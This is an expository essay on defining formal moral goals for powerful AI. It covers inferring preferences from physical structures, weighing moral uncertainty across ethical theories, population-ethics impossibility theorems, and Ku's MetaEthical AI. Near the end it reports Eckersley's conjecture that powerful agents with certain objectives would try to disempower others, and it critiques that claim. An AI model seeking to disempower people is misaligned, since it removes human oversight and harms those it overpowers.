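Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with inputs and outputs, but finding such systems is half of Oesterheld's task. The universal prior is also awkward because one possible device is an interpreter that can run any agent description. Describing an agent as a device therefore never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits. They weaken this effect with a prior that penalises long computations. Under that prior, a being's moral weight would depend partly on how long its behaviour takes to compute.

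One could also reduce the number of voters. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) first selects an "entity-set", a collection of patterns extended through space and time, before addressing which of them are agents. One candidate entity-set comes from Randall Beer's account of self-maintaining patterns in the Game of Life. Using it would exclude scattered cells at opposite ends of the world from the sum. But under Beer's definition, a disturbed pattern loses its identity even if it later recovers. Applied to people, this could wrongly imply that a patient who wakes from a coma is no longer the same entity.

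### Structures that want to be what they are

The rocks in the example lean towards "on" by accident. Goals that fit a structure perfectly are a more serious problem. Oesterheld expects the prior to rule these out as contrived, but a rough calculation suggests that it often won't if P(u) is the universal prior.

Take a patch of 1,000 cells that are all off. An indifferent chooser, picking at random, would produce this pattern with probability 2^−1000. A chooser whose goal was to have the patch all off at that moment would produce it almost every time. Describing this goal takes perhaps 100 bits, which would give it a prior of about 2^−100. After weighting by the prior, the goal explains the pattern better than indifference does by a factor of roughly 2^900. The formula therefore assigns the empty patch a very definite preference for being empty, which is already satisfied.

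A random-looking patch gains much less, because describing its exact pattern takes about 1,000 bits and the lower prior cancels the advantage. So histories with large uniform regions score well, and an agent that maximised the sum might make the whole world uniform. Excluding all goals that concern the structure itself would prevent this, but it would also exclude a person's wish to stay alive.

niplav (2023), a blogger who criticises preference utilitarianism, reaches a similar point without the arithmetic. If we judge only by behaviour, every physical system has preferences, and any system in equilibrium seems to have achieved them. niplav calls this "clearly nonsensical". Evolution also behaves rather like an agent, but few people feel obliged to spend resources on copying and storing as much DNA as possible.

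Optimisation makes the problem worse, because Oesterheld's sum includes every structure in the history, even those that someone creates on purpose. niplav imagines breeding or raising people to have an intense preference for having been born, whether or not they enjoy their lives. The being that most strongly prefers to exist could be a bacterium-sized web of diamond. A preference for as many copies of itself as possible would be worse still, since a universe that satisfied it would contain little besides those copies.

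### What the likelihood takes for granted

Oesterheld leaves P(str@i | u) to a future theory of rational choice, and philosophers disagree about what that theory should be. In Newcomb's problem, an open box contains a thousand dollars, and a closed box contains a million only if a reliable predictor predicted that you would leave the open box behind. Taking only the closed box is rational under evidential decision theory, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theory favors taking both, because your choice can't change what is already inside. Someone who takes only the closed box therefore looks like a competent money-seeker under the first theory but not the second. The formula would assign the same physical structure different preferences, and different welfare, depending on which theory we put into it.

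Even a settled theory of rationality would not tell us how rational a given structure is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. One might hope that a preference for simple explanations would eliminate the silly combinations, but these are among the simplest:

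- a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with the negative of that reward.

They also argue that reversing both the planner and the reward of a reasonable explanation gives an equally good fit, at nearly the same complexity, with exactly opposite values. (Both results assume a reasonable programming language, and nobody has a precise definition of one.)

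In the invented example, suppose the agent is equally likely to be rational or perversely anti-rational. A perverse agent that wants the cell on behaves like a rational agent that wants it off, so the likelihood of each goal becomes (0.05 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.275. The prior alone then determines the result, as it does for the rocks, and the agent leans towards "on" by 0.13.

Oesterheld avoids this by assuming approximate rationality, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption because it cannot be derived from observation. The assumption seems reasonable, but people depart from rationality in systematic ways. For example, it would suggest that someone who has tried and failed to quit smoking twenty times wants to smoke.

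A related problem is that measures of how strongly a system pursues a goal can fail to distinguish seeking an outcome from avoiding it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a policy by how well it matches policies that reach a given level of utility but are otherwise as random as possible. A mouse that always avoids the cheese can score as high for the goal of getting cheese as a mouse that always finds it. This is reasonable for judging whether the result is an accident, but for a moral goal, the most important thing to identify is whether the mouse wants the cheese or wants to avoid it.

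The priors are also left open, and Oesterheld accepts that they are ultimately subjective. Even the universal prior depends on the programming language, so someone could reverse the preference assigned to the rocks by choosing a language in which "off" is shorter to write than "on".

The utilities of different individuals also have no common scale. The functions u and 2u describe the same preferences, but 2u counts for twice as much in a sum. Oesterheld sets this problem aside, or hopes that applying the same formula to every structure is fair enough. The problem is hard to set aside because the sum runs over all utility functions, including scaled-up copies such as 10^100 × u. These take only a few more bits to describe, so their size outweighs their lower prior. Limiting utilities to the range from 0 to 1, as he suggests in a footnote, prevents this. But if we stretch everyone's utilities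 to fill that range, a being that wants only a cup of tea counts as much as one that wants only for its torture to stop.

### Happiness as believing that one's preferences are fulfilled

Many utilitarians care about how life feels to the person living it, and a deceived person may feel fine while her preferences go unfulfilled. Oesterheld, in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models* (2018), a preprint without peer review, adapts the formula to this view. It identifies happiness with believing that one's preferences are fulfilled. For an agent a at time i,

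H(a@i) = Σ_u P(u | a@i) × E[u(h) | a].

The formula now uses an expected utility instead of the actual utility u(h), and one could in principle infer this expected utility from the agent's physical configuration. Oesterheld's example is Anna, whose main goal is to preserve the environment. She has read books, studied statistics and visited the Arctic, and her memories encode what she found. If histories that contain a brain like hers usually have a damaged environment, she counts as unhappy under the formula.

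In the invented example, suppose the distant cell is actually on, but histories in which it is off account for 90% of the total probability of histories containing the agent. The agent's welfare is only 0.096 under the original formula, while its hedonic welfare is 0.685 × 0.9 + 0.096 × 0.1, or about 0.63.

The change also removes the rocks' votes on the distant cell. H depends on a structure's configuration and not on the rest of the actual history, so switching the cell changes a rock's welfare only if the switch changes the rock itself. But this means the only way to improve the world is to change which structures exist. A powerful agent could make brains of the kind that usually occur in good histories and leave the rest of the world in ruins. How well this would work depends on the probabilities of different histories, which the preprint doesn't specify.

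Oesterheld also points out that a brain may encode information its owner can't access, so the formula can overestimate what people know. People also misuse the information they do have. In his example, Bob knows enough to put his chance of dying in a car crash next year at 0.01%, but he thinks he is a better driver than most and feels as if it were 0.0001%, so he is happier than the formula implies. The formula also gives old beliefs as much weight as new ones, although winning the lottery delights people for a while and then makes less difference. Looking only at recent changes in belief would help, but that requires deciding which earlier structure was the same person. Oesterheld suggests abstracting from the physical details to the algorithm a brain implements, but admits that it is hard to tell which algorithm a physical system is running.

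### Whether physics determines who has preferences

These difficulties suggest that preferences may not be in the physical description at all, and that an observer has to supply them. A result in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) supports this. The paper interprets a system by inventing an environment that the system might believe it is in, with a hidden signal that marks success. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. The paper proves that every deterministic behaviour is the uniquely best one for some such environment. For a rock, this could be a world in which doing anything other than what the rock does makes success permanently impossible.

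McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for detecting agents from behaviour alone, and say that the approach of Orseau and colleagues has to overcome it. The theorem is less of a problem for a formula that ranks interpretations, which McGregor and colleagues say their own framework can't yet do. Oesterheld's prior does rank them, but his argument then depends mostly on that prior, which is the part he calls subjective.

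Beliefs, like goals, seem to depend on how an observer interprets a system. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows that an observer can interpret any system that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The observer imposes these beliefs from outside, and they may be trivial.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on four choices: where its boundary lies, which causal variables describe it, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of doing so, and a rock can be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The argument is philosophical, and the paper leaves a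 formal proof to later work.

Oesterheld's formula avoids some of these choices. It doesn't require choosing a boundary, because it includes every boundary, and it doesn't require a structure to cause its own actions or to adapt. But it still needs a standard for meaningful goals, which the prior and the likelihood provide. A definition can stipulate that standard and be exact, but critics can still ask why the standard should decide whose wishes count.

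Some researchers examine a system's internal processes instead of its behaviour. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour can mislead about the processes that produce it, and derives a condition from those processes. Such a condition could exclude rocks from the sum, but meeting it wouldn't show that an entity belongs there. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions the assumptions behind both behavioural and internal tests, and proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

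*Artificial Empathy* (2026) describes a detector that uses a trained learning agent as its template. It looks for parts of the environment that it can predict with variations of the agent's dynamics, and it can distinguish simple agents from random motion. This result is encouraging as engineering, but a moral goal built on the detector would probably overlook minds unlike the template.

The experiments closest to Oesterheld's setting use Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), researchers hid information from four moving, self-maintaining patterns and observed how they coped, to see where they fall on a spectrum of agency. But the researchers knew in advance which patterns to test. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), which checks whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with rational beliefs and goals, also leaves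 open how to extract a candidate system from a closed universe. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, also describes agency as a matter of degree, but treats the precise definition of goals and beliefs as an open problem.

Even a perfect detector of preferences might be detecting the wrong thing, because Oesterheld's formula counts preferences whether or not the entity that has them is conscious. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several philosophers who would allow this, including Ladak, who concludes that AI systems with sufficiently complex preferences and goals may have moral standing without consciousness. People who think only conscious beings count could multiply each structure's welfare by the probability that it is conscious.

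*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) attempts to assess the evidence for such probabilities. It finds that the evidence strongly favours consciousness in chickens and favours it even more strongly in humans. The evidence counts against consciousness in the large language models of 2024, and much more strongly against it in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. In each case someone has already picked out the system to assess, but Oesterheld's sum would need such a probability for every finite set of cells.

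## Handling uncertainty about which entities and theories count

One way to act on doubt about who counts is to multiply a being's welfare by the probability that it is conscious. But if utility is a function of the complete physical state of the world, it isn't obvious what the doubt is about. Suppose ten hens live in Nora's station, and the only working heater can warm either Nora's room or the henhouse. If the atoms there determine the utility, someone who knew the position of every one would seem to have nothing left to be unsure about, yet they could still wonder how much the hens matter.

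### Two readings of moral uncertainty

On one reading, the utility function U(h) is fixed, but the agent doesn't know the function's values. For instance, Oesterheld's formula uses Bayesian inference to give each hen an exact degree of moral standing. Nobody can calculate that degree, so on this reading doubt about a hen's standing is logical uncertainty.

On the other reading, the function takes a second argument, U(h, t), where t is the correct moral theory. The agent has credences (degrees of belief) in theories as well as in histories, and the expected utility of an act A is

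EU(A) = Σ P_A(h, t) × U(h, t), summed over all histories h and theories t.

The agent can now know all the physics and still be unsure about t. But the definition has to specify what makes a theory correct, or t is undefined and the goal fails the first of the five tests. It could define t by some physical fact or by the outcome of a hypothetical deliberation. In either case, the history and the definition together determine t, so utility is once again a function of h alone.

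Arbital's entry on moral uncertainty calls a function of the second kind a *meta-utility function*. In its example, eating cake is worth €8 in worlds where Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and €10 in worlds where Kennedy shot Oswald, so an agent with this goal has a reason to study political history. The *ideal target* is the value the function would take if the agent had updated on all possible evidence.

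The hens fit the same pattern. Suppose warming Nora is worth 1, and warming a hen is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0.01, depending on whether some unknown fact holds. Warming all ten hens has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05, so an agent that must choose now warms the hens. If it could first learn whether the fact holds, it would warm the hens half the time, for a value of 10, and Nora the other half, for a value of 1, which averages 5.5. Finding out is therefore worth up to 0.45, almost half as much as warming Nora.

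This is why Arbital's condition requires that some conceivable observation bear on the question. If none does, as with the coin in the destroyed box, the agent values each hen at 0.505 forever, so a designer who specifies even odds and no way to revise them has in effect set the weight at 0.505.

People often can't tell whether their uncertainty is empirical or normative. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, separates the empirical question of whether fish feel pain from the normative question of whether their suffering is as bad as ours. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that this difference shouldn't affect how we decide. In their example, Sophie is certain that she shouldn't eat an animal that is a person, but she doesn't know whether chickens are persons. She also doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens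 experience or about what makes something a person. It would be bizarre if she had to settle that before deciding whether to eat chicken.

They add that moral truths may be necessary truths, but so are mathematical ones, and we bet on those as we do on other uncertain claims. To someone who hasn't worked it out, a bet that pays $1 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7 is worth 10 cents. The analogy supports treating moral and mathematical doubt alike, but any computer can be used to confirm that the digit isn't a 7. Moral doubt can be resolved in a similar way only if the goal's definition includes a procedure for doing so.

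### Averaging over theories

MacAskill and his co-authors recommend maximising *expected choiceworthiness* when the theories share a scale. If cᵢ(A) is how good option A is according to theory Tᵢ, then

EC(A) = Σ P(Tᵢ) × cᵢ(A), summed over all theories.

In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins uses the example of a lottery winner who wants to give the money away. One theory favours the most effective charity, and the other gives extra weight to close relatives.

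| Option | Impartial theory (credence 0.4) | Family theory (credence 0.6) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 1000 | 40 | 424 |
| Family | 10 | 60 | 40 |

The rule recommends the charity, although the winner thinks the family theory is more likely to be true. Makins compares this to wearing a seatbelt. You probably won't crash, but much more is at stake if you do.

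The main alternative to averaging across theories is to follow the one that seems most likely. This ignores the stakes, and the result depends on how one counts theories. Suppose Sophie has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which permits killing one person to save ten, and 40% in a theory that forbids it. The rule permits the killing. If she then notices that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30%, the theory that forbids the killing becomes the most likely, though she has learned nothing that bears on the case. In a formal goal, such verdicts would depend on how whoever wrote it listed the theories. Averaging avoids this, because the two versions still have a combined weight of 60%.

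### The two-envelopes problem

Averaging two theories requires a common scale, which the theories themselves don't provide. In the lottery example, multiplying the family theory's values by 50 turns them into 2000 and 3000. That doesn't change what the theory recommends, but the family now has the higher average, 1804 to 1600.

The same difficulty affects the hens. Suppose we have equal credence in a theory on which a hen counts as much as a human and one on which it counts 0.01 as much. If we fix the value of a human at 1, a hen is worth 0.505 on average. If we instead fix the value of a hen at 1, a human is worth either 1 or 100, or 50.5 on average, so a hen is worth 1/50.5 of a human, or about 0.02.

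| Held fixed | Human and hen, equal-weight theory | Human and hen, low-weight theory | Average values | Hen in human units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.01 | 1 and 0.505 | 0.505 |
| Hen | 1 and 1 | 100 and 1 | 50.5 and 1 | about 0.02 |

Ten hens together count for about five times as much as Nora in the first row and a fifth as much in the second, so the choice of unit determines who gets the heater.

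The name comes from a puzzle in which one of two envelopes contains twice as much money as the other. If yours contains x, the other seems equally likely to contain 2x or x/2, an average of 1.25x, so you should swap. But after you swap, the same reasoning implies that you should swap back.

We can see what has gone wrong by letting a human be worth k on the low-weight theory, so that a hen is worth k/100 there. The ratio of the average values is then

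(1 + k/100) / (1 + k).

Setting k to 1 gives 0.505, setting it to 10 gives exactly 0.1, and setting it to 100 gives about 0.02. We can get any answer between 0.01 and 1 by choosing k, so the credences alone don't determine an exchange rate. In the money puzzle, the dollars in the envelopes provide a common unit, but moral theories have no obvious equivalent.

### Where a common unit might come from

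*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* surveys the main proposals and finds significant objections to all of them, but also some reason for optimism. Jacob Ross proposes finding two outcomes that the theories don't dispute and using the difference between them as the unit. For the hens, this might mean holding the human, Nora, fixed, on the grounds that both theories agree about her.

But theories can agree in more than one place. MacAskill and his co-authors compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Both imply that saving two identical lives is twice as good as saving one, so the value of one life looks like a natural unit. Suppose a drug gives each person nine more years, and prioritarianism values a life at the square root of its length. Saving a 16-year-old is worth 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on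 prioritarianism. Saving a 64-year-old is also worth 9 on utilitarianism, but √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on prioritarianism. One prioritarian unit therefore equals 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 16.5 in the second.

MacAskill has suggested that choiceworthiness may be an objective quantity like electric charge, which exists whatever units we choose. If so, one value of k is correct, but nobody has a way to measure choiceworthiness as physicists measure charge.

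Makins would instead ask how much the agent desires each option on the supposition that a given theory is true. One agent's desires can share a scale even if the theories don't. The method also covers theories like the Ten Commandments, which neither assign numbers to options nor rank them. A formal goal that used this method would need to specify whose desires count, and it would include that person's selfishness, since Makins allows the desires to be a compromise between morality and self-interest.

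Jennifer Rose Carr's proposal leaves theories out altogether. The agent has credences about the genuine degree of choiceworthiness of an option, whatever that is, and takes the average:

E[u(A)] = Σ P(u(A) = λ) × λ, summed over the possible values λ.

This fits the first reading of moral uncertainty very well. If the goal's definition fixes U, the value of a warm hen and the value of a warm human are both numbers on U's own scale. The agent may be unsure about both, but it doesn't need to choose which to hold fixed. Aboodi thinks the method can still be implemented, but argues that value comparisons need justification even after theories are removed. In a formal goal, the goal's author has to provide that justification, because some line of the definition determines how much one hen's welfare adds to U compared with one human's.

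### When one theory swamps the others

Even when moral theories are compared in a stated common unit, the results can be extreme. Hedden's *Does MITE Make Right?* considers an agent unsure whether to accept Totalism, on which a world is as good as its total happiness, or Averagism, on which its average happiness matters. A policy would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve everyone's happiness from x to x/2. Total happiness would rise by 6 billion x, while the average would fall by x/2. If we use these numbers directly, the agent should adopt the policy unless it is more than 99.9999999916% confident in Averagism.

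Multiplying Averagism's values by 12 billion would make the theories balance here at even credences. But with the same fall in the average, Totalism would dominate again if the increase in population were larger, and Averagism would dominate if it were smaller. Any multiplier implies a population size at which the balance tips, and Hedden finds nothing in either theory that determines what that size should be. He concludes that maximising across theories is unworkable, and tentatively suggests that no important sense of "ought" depends on one's uncertainty about fundamental moral facts. That may be right about blame and obligation, but anyone specifying a formal goal must still assign a number to each kind of welfare, even if they refuse to average across theories.

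Infinite values are worse. Makins notes that an option that is infinitely good on one theory and infinitely bad on another has no expected choiceworthiness. The goal then fails the second test. Limiting every theory's values to a finite range prevents this, but we still have to decide how wide each range should be.

### Giving every theory an equal say

To treat moral theories fairly, Ted Lockhart proposes giving each one the same range of scores in any decision. The best available option gets the same maximum score under every theory, and the worst gets the same minimum score.

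MacAskill and colleagues show that giving theories equal ranges isn't very fair. Suppose Sophie could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from forcing 10 billion people to live in agony to saving 10 billion lives. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which acts are either permissible or forbidden, and lying is forbidden. If we equalise the ranges over all possible decisions, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as 10 billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. So she shouldn't lie, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

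They propose equalising the variance instead, which is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. The absolutist theory puts almost every option at the top or bottom of its scale, so it has a large variance for its range, and normalising shrinks the gap between lying and telling the truth. One of their two arguments is geometric. With two options, we can plot each theory as a point whose coordinates are its two scores. Theories that are indifferent between the options lie on a diagonal line and have no influence on the choice. A theory's distance from the line therefore measures its influence, and is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores. Equal influence then means equal variance, and the same reasoning works for any finite number of options. The other argument, which they find more compelling, measures a theory's influence by how much we would expect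 a tiny rise in its credence to improve the decision by that theory's own standards. Equalising this influence also equalises the variance.

With only two options, however, equal variance gives every theory that isn't indifferent the same gap in value between the options. At even credences, the heater decision becomes a tie. At 51% against 49%, the theory with 51% decides the choice, however much is at stake under the other. MacAskill and his co-authors reserve the method for theories whose stakes can't be compared, so they can accept this. But the method can't be used to determine whether the hens' suffering is grave or trivial.

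Variance also depends on how we count options. In one of their examples, two theories each have a variance of 54 over four options. When one option turns out to be two equivalent ones, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so the theories no longer have equal influence. Their solution is a measure that gives each option a size, so that splitting an option splits its size too.

They tentatively prefer to normalise over the options available in each decision, partly because nobody could say how an option ranks among all conceivable ones. For a utility function over world histories, it is more natural to normalise over all possible histories, because the function's scale can't change with the available options and nobody expects to evaluate it exactly anyway. But this requires a measure over all possible histories, and the obvious candidate is the universal prior. Total utilitarianism has infinite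 variance under this prior, because programs can generate worlds with populations far larger than the reciprocals of the programs' weights, so there is no finite number to divide by.

### Rankings, votes and bargains

Some moral theories rank options without measuring how far apart they are, so they provide no numbers to average. MacAskill and his co-authors read Kant as holding that murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but that it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger.

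For such theories they recommend the Borda rule from voting theory. An option's score under a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. Its total score is the sum of these scores, each weighted by credence in the theory. In their example, Julia is a judge who is confident that a murder suspect is innocent but knows that a crowd will riot if she acquits him. She could convict him, order a retrial or acquit him.

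- With 35% credence, she ranks them convict, retrial, acquit.
- With 34% credence, she ranks them retrial, acquit, convict.
- With 31% credence, she ranks them acquit, retrial, convict.

Convicting is the option most likely to be right, but it comes last in the other two rankings. The retrial comes first or second in all three and wins under the Borda rule with a score of 0.68. Acquitting gets −0.08 and convicting −0.60.

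The result can depend on options that nobody chooses. In another example, a manager has 30% credence in the ranking A, B, C, 30% in B, C, A and 40% in C, A, B. The Borda rule selects C, but if candidate A withdraws, the rule selects B. No utility function can behave like this, because its ranking of B's world and C's world can't depend on whether A is available.

One could define the score over all possible histories instead:

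U(h) = Σ P(Tᵢ) × [share of histories ranked below h by Tᵢ − share ranked above h].

This function has a definite value between −1 and 1 for every history, given a measure over histories and a complete ranking for each theory. But the values look arbitrary, because two histories that differ only slightly in moral terms get very different values if the measure puts many other histories between them.

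Other voting systems look for an option that beats every rival head-to-head. MacAskill and his co-authors reject them because raising one's credence in a theory can make the winner worse according to that theory. When no option beats all the others, one such system picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. In their example, a military commander using this system chooses to arm her soldiers heavily. When her credence in a strict rule-based theory rises from 1/16 to 1/4, the system switches to bombing an ammunition factory, which is worse according to that theory. An agent that is supposed to learn about ethics shouldn't respond to evidence this way.

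*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* doubts that a sensible theory could be purely ordinal. Such a theory could rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it couldn't imply that the bombing is much worse than the other two. The paper suggests representing vague theories by a set of utility functions and making definite claims only where all the functions agree. This better captures theories that have some idea of "much worse" but no exact numbers. For purely ordinal theories, however, the resulting decision rules generally forbid an option only if some alternative is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. A goal defined by a set of utility functions also has no single value for each world, so it fails the second test by design.

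Bargaining can produce a compromise between theories without putting their utilities on a common scale. John Nash's 1950 solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement. Rescaling one party's utilities multiplies every product by the same number, so the same option still has the largest product. In the heater example, assume the heater can divide its time and each theory's fallback is its own worst outcome. If the henhouse gets a fraction a of the time, the gains are 9a on the equal-weight theory and 0.9 × (1 − a) on the low-weight one. The product is largest when a is 1/2, so Nora and the hens each get the heater half the time.

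If the fallback is instead that Nora keeps the heater, giving the hens any time with it is a loss under the low-weight theory, so no bargain is possible and the hens stay cold. A formal goal that used bargaining would have to define the fallback, and that choice affects the outcome as much as the choice of unit did.

### Eckersley's case against utility functions

All these methods try to construct an acceptable ranking of worlds. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that no such ranking exists when the worlds differ in how many people they contain. He relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, the simplest of which uses four conditions.

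1. Adding lives worth living, while also making everyone else better off, doesn't make a world worse.
2. Given some people at a high level of welfare, we can add enough people at a low level that it would be at least as good for everyone to be equal at a level in between, even one only slightly above the low level.
3. If two worlds have the same number of people, and one is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.
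4. Some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, whose members all have very low positive welfare.

The following invented worlds show how these conditions collide.

| World | Population and welfare | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| W₂ | 1 million at 101, 999 million at 1 | 1.1 billion | 1.1 |
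| W₃ | 1 billion at 2 | 2 billion | 2 |
| W₄ | 1 billion at 3 | 3 billion | 3 |

Suppose W₁ is a population of the kind the fourth condition describes, and adding 999 million people is enough to satisfy the second. By the first condition, W₂ is at least as good as W₁. By the second, W₃ is at least as good as W₂. By the third, W₄ is better than W₃, so it is also better than W₁. But the fourth condition requires W₁ to be at least as good as W₄.

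A utility function gives each world one number, so its ranking can't be cyclic, and it must violate at least one of the conditions. Total welfare violates the fourth, and average welfare violates the first. Eckersley accepts that one could defend violating a particular condition, as some philosophers do, but he thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a powerful system when people are so uncertain and divided about which condition to give up. Learning the function from human feedback doesn't avoid the problem if the result is still a complete ranking.

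He proposes making the objective uncertain. One version is a partial order, which leaves some pairs of worlds unranked. At least two of the conditions must then be left open, because if only one were, the others would still form a chain that settled the comparison. The other version assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one condition, so with n conditions the probabilities of breaking each must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/n or more. In the example, the agent must give at least one condition at least a 25% chance of being broken.

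An agent that assigns probabilities to rankings and maximises expected choiceworthiness is still subject to the theorem. The average of several utility functions is itself a utility function, with one number for each world, so it violates a condition too. If we give total and average welfare equal credence and use the numbers in the table, W₁ scores about 50 million and W₄ about 1.5 billion. The agent is only 50% confident that the fourth condition is wrong, but when choosing between these two worlds, it acts as if it were certain. Rescaling the theories may change which condition it violates, but it will always violate one. Eckersley makes a similar point about weighted combinations and parliaments of theories.

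To avoid breaking the conditions, the agent needs a different decision rule as well as uncertain values. Eckersley suggests acting only when one option beats the next best by some margin of probability, and otherwise asking for supervision. This seems sensible for a medical system with doctors nearby. It is harder to apply to a goal that covers entire histories of the universe, because waiting for an answer also leads to one of those histories. Eckersley also admits that inaction can break the conditions.

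The theorem is also compatible with a well-defined moral utility function, since total welfare gives an exact number for each of the four worlds. The theorem rules out a function that satisfies all four intuitions, so any policy that consistently ranks the worlds has to give up one of the intuitions, whether or not anyone writes the policy down as a formula. The argument is therefore better as a warning against locking in a ranking too early than as a proof that no ranking can be right. A goal that leaves its ranking open to evidence addresses part of that warning, although its ideal target would still violate one of the intuitions.

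Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives won't unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. The sealed coin example suggests that uncertainty alone can't produce this difference, because an agent that averages its theories and expects no further evidence behaves exactly like one that is certain of the average.

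## Deriving the goal from chosen people's brains

A designer can choose some people and define the goal by what their brains compute, which avoids having to set a moral weight for every rock, hen and theory. If those people would care about hens after thinking it through, the goal gives hens as much weight as those people would. June Ku's MetaEthical AI starts from a complete description of the chosen brains, while Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA has the AI find the people itself. In both, a being outside the group counts only as much as someone in the group would want it to.

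### From a brain to beliefs and preferences

Ku introduced MetaEthical AI, a utility function written as a program for an infinitely powerful computer, in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*. The program takes two inputs, a causal model of the world and a set of causal models of adult human brains, all complete down to the lowest level. It is written in setlX, a language with a precise meaning in set theory, so the code is also a mathematical definition.

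The program first matches each brain with a *decision algorithm*, which describes the brain in terms of beliefs and preferences instead of cells and signals. The algorithm must have the same causal structure as the brain, and the two must change in step for every possible input, including inputs the brain never receives. Ku draws on the philosopher David Chalmers's account of when a physical system carries out a computation. An algorithm that only replayed one day of Nora's brain activity would not qualify, because it wouldn't react if someone unexpectedly shouted her name.

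Many algorithms may still fit, so the program selects one that compresses the brain's behaviour well and is charitable, meaning that it makes the person's beliefs coherent and her actions sensible given what she wants. The prior and likelihood in Oesterheld's formula serve a similar purpose, but Ku's program interprets only the chosen brains, so the goal doesn't include preferences attributed to objects such as rocks.

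The program must then determine what the beliefs and preferences are about. In Ku's theory, sensory states refer only to themselves, and every other meaning is built from them using logic and causation. Nora's idea of her heater might mean "whatever causes these feelings of warmth when I turn this knob". Ku thinks that reading is justified only if her brain reasons about causes in ways that the simpler reading, "these feelings of warmth", would not explain.

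Two concepts can also differ in meaning while referring to the same things. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may refer to the same animals in our world but to different ones in another. Ku therefore treats a concept's meaning as a function from possible worlds to the things the concept refers to in each. A utility function over worlds needs meanings of this kind because a powerful agent will compare many worlds unlike ours.

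### The rational utility function

Nora's current preferences may reflect haste or prejudice, so Ku relies on *higher-order preferences*, which concern what to value and how to decide. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. A brain's *rational utility function* is the one its decision algorithm would arrive at if it better satisfied its higher-order preferences, without unrelated changes to its values.

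Ku first tried to read these higher-order criteria out of the brain and apply them directly, but came to think that brains are too messy for that. The program instead simulates many possible continuations of the brain and combines the values they end up with. A continuation gets more weight if it satisfies the person's own criteria, and less if her values changed for other reasons, such as noise, bias or mere association. Ku calls the absence of these distortions *agential identity*.

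Suppose Nora currently gives a hen's warmth 0.1 times the importance she gives her own, but doesn't want to discount suffering just because it is unfamiliar. The scores below and the rule that multiplies them to get the weight are invented.

| Continuation | Criteria satisfied | Identity kept | Weight | Hen's importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.1 |
| Studies hens and reflects | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
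| Undergoes hypnosis to love all animals | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.0 |

The weighted average is about 0.50. A more lenient measure of identity that gave hypnosis 0.5 would raise the average to about 0.62. So a seemingly technical choice about what counts as distortion changes how much a hen matters.

People may also disagree about whether something is a bias or a taste, and some of what makes people individual looks like distortion. Ku replies that a value's content is irrelevant to whether it is distorted. A change in someone's values is a distortion if it isn't governed by the satisfaction of her higher-order criteria. A criterion that she eventually rejects isn't a distortion, but more like a reason that other reasons outweighed. This defines distortion, but the program still needs a rate for trading better reasoning against it, and Nora's own criteria may not determine one.

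### Combining people

The last step merges the individual functions into one social ranking of outcomes. In the first version, each person's function was also only a ranking. An agent can't use a ranking alone to choose between a middling outcome for certain and a coin flip between the best and the worst. When a reader pointed this out, Ku agreed that people's preferences would have to cover lotteries as well as outcomes.

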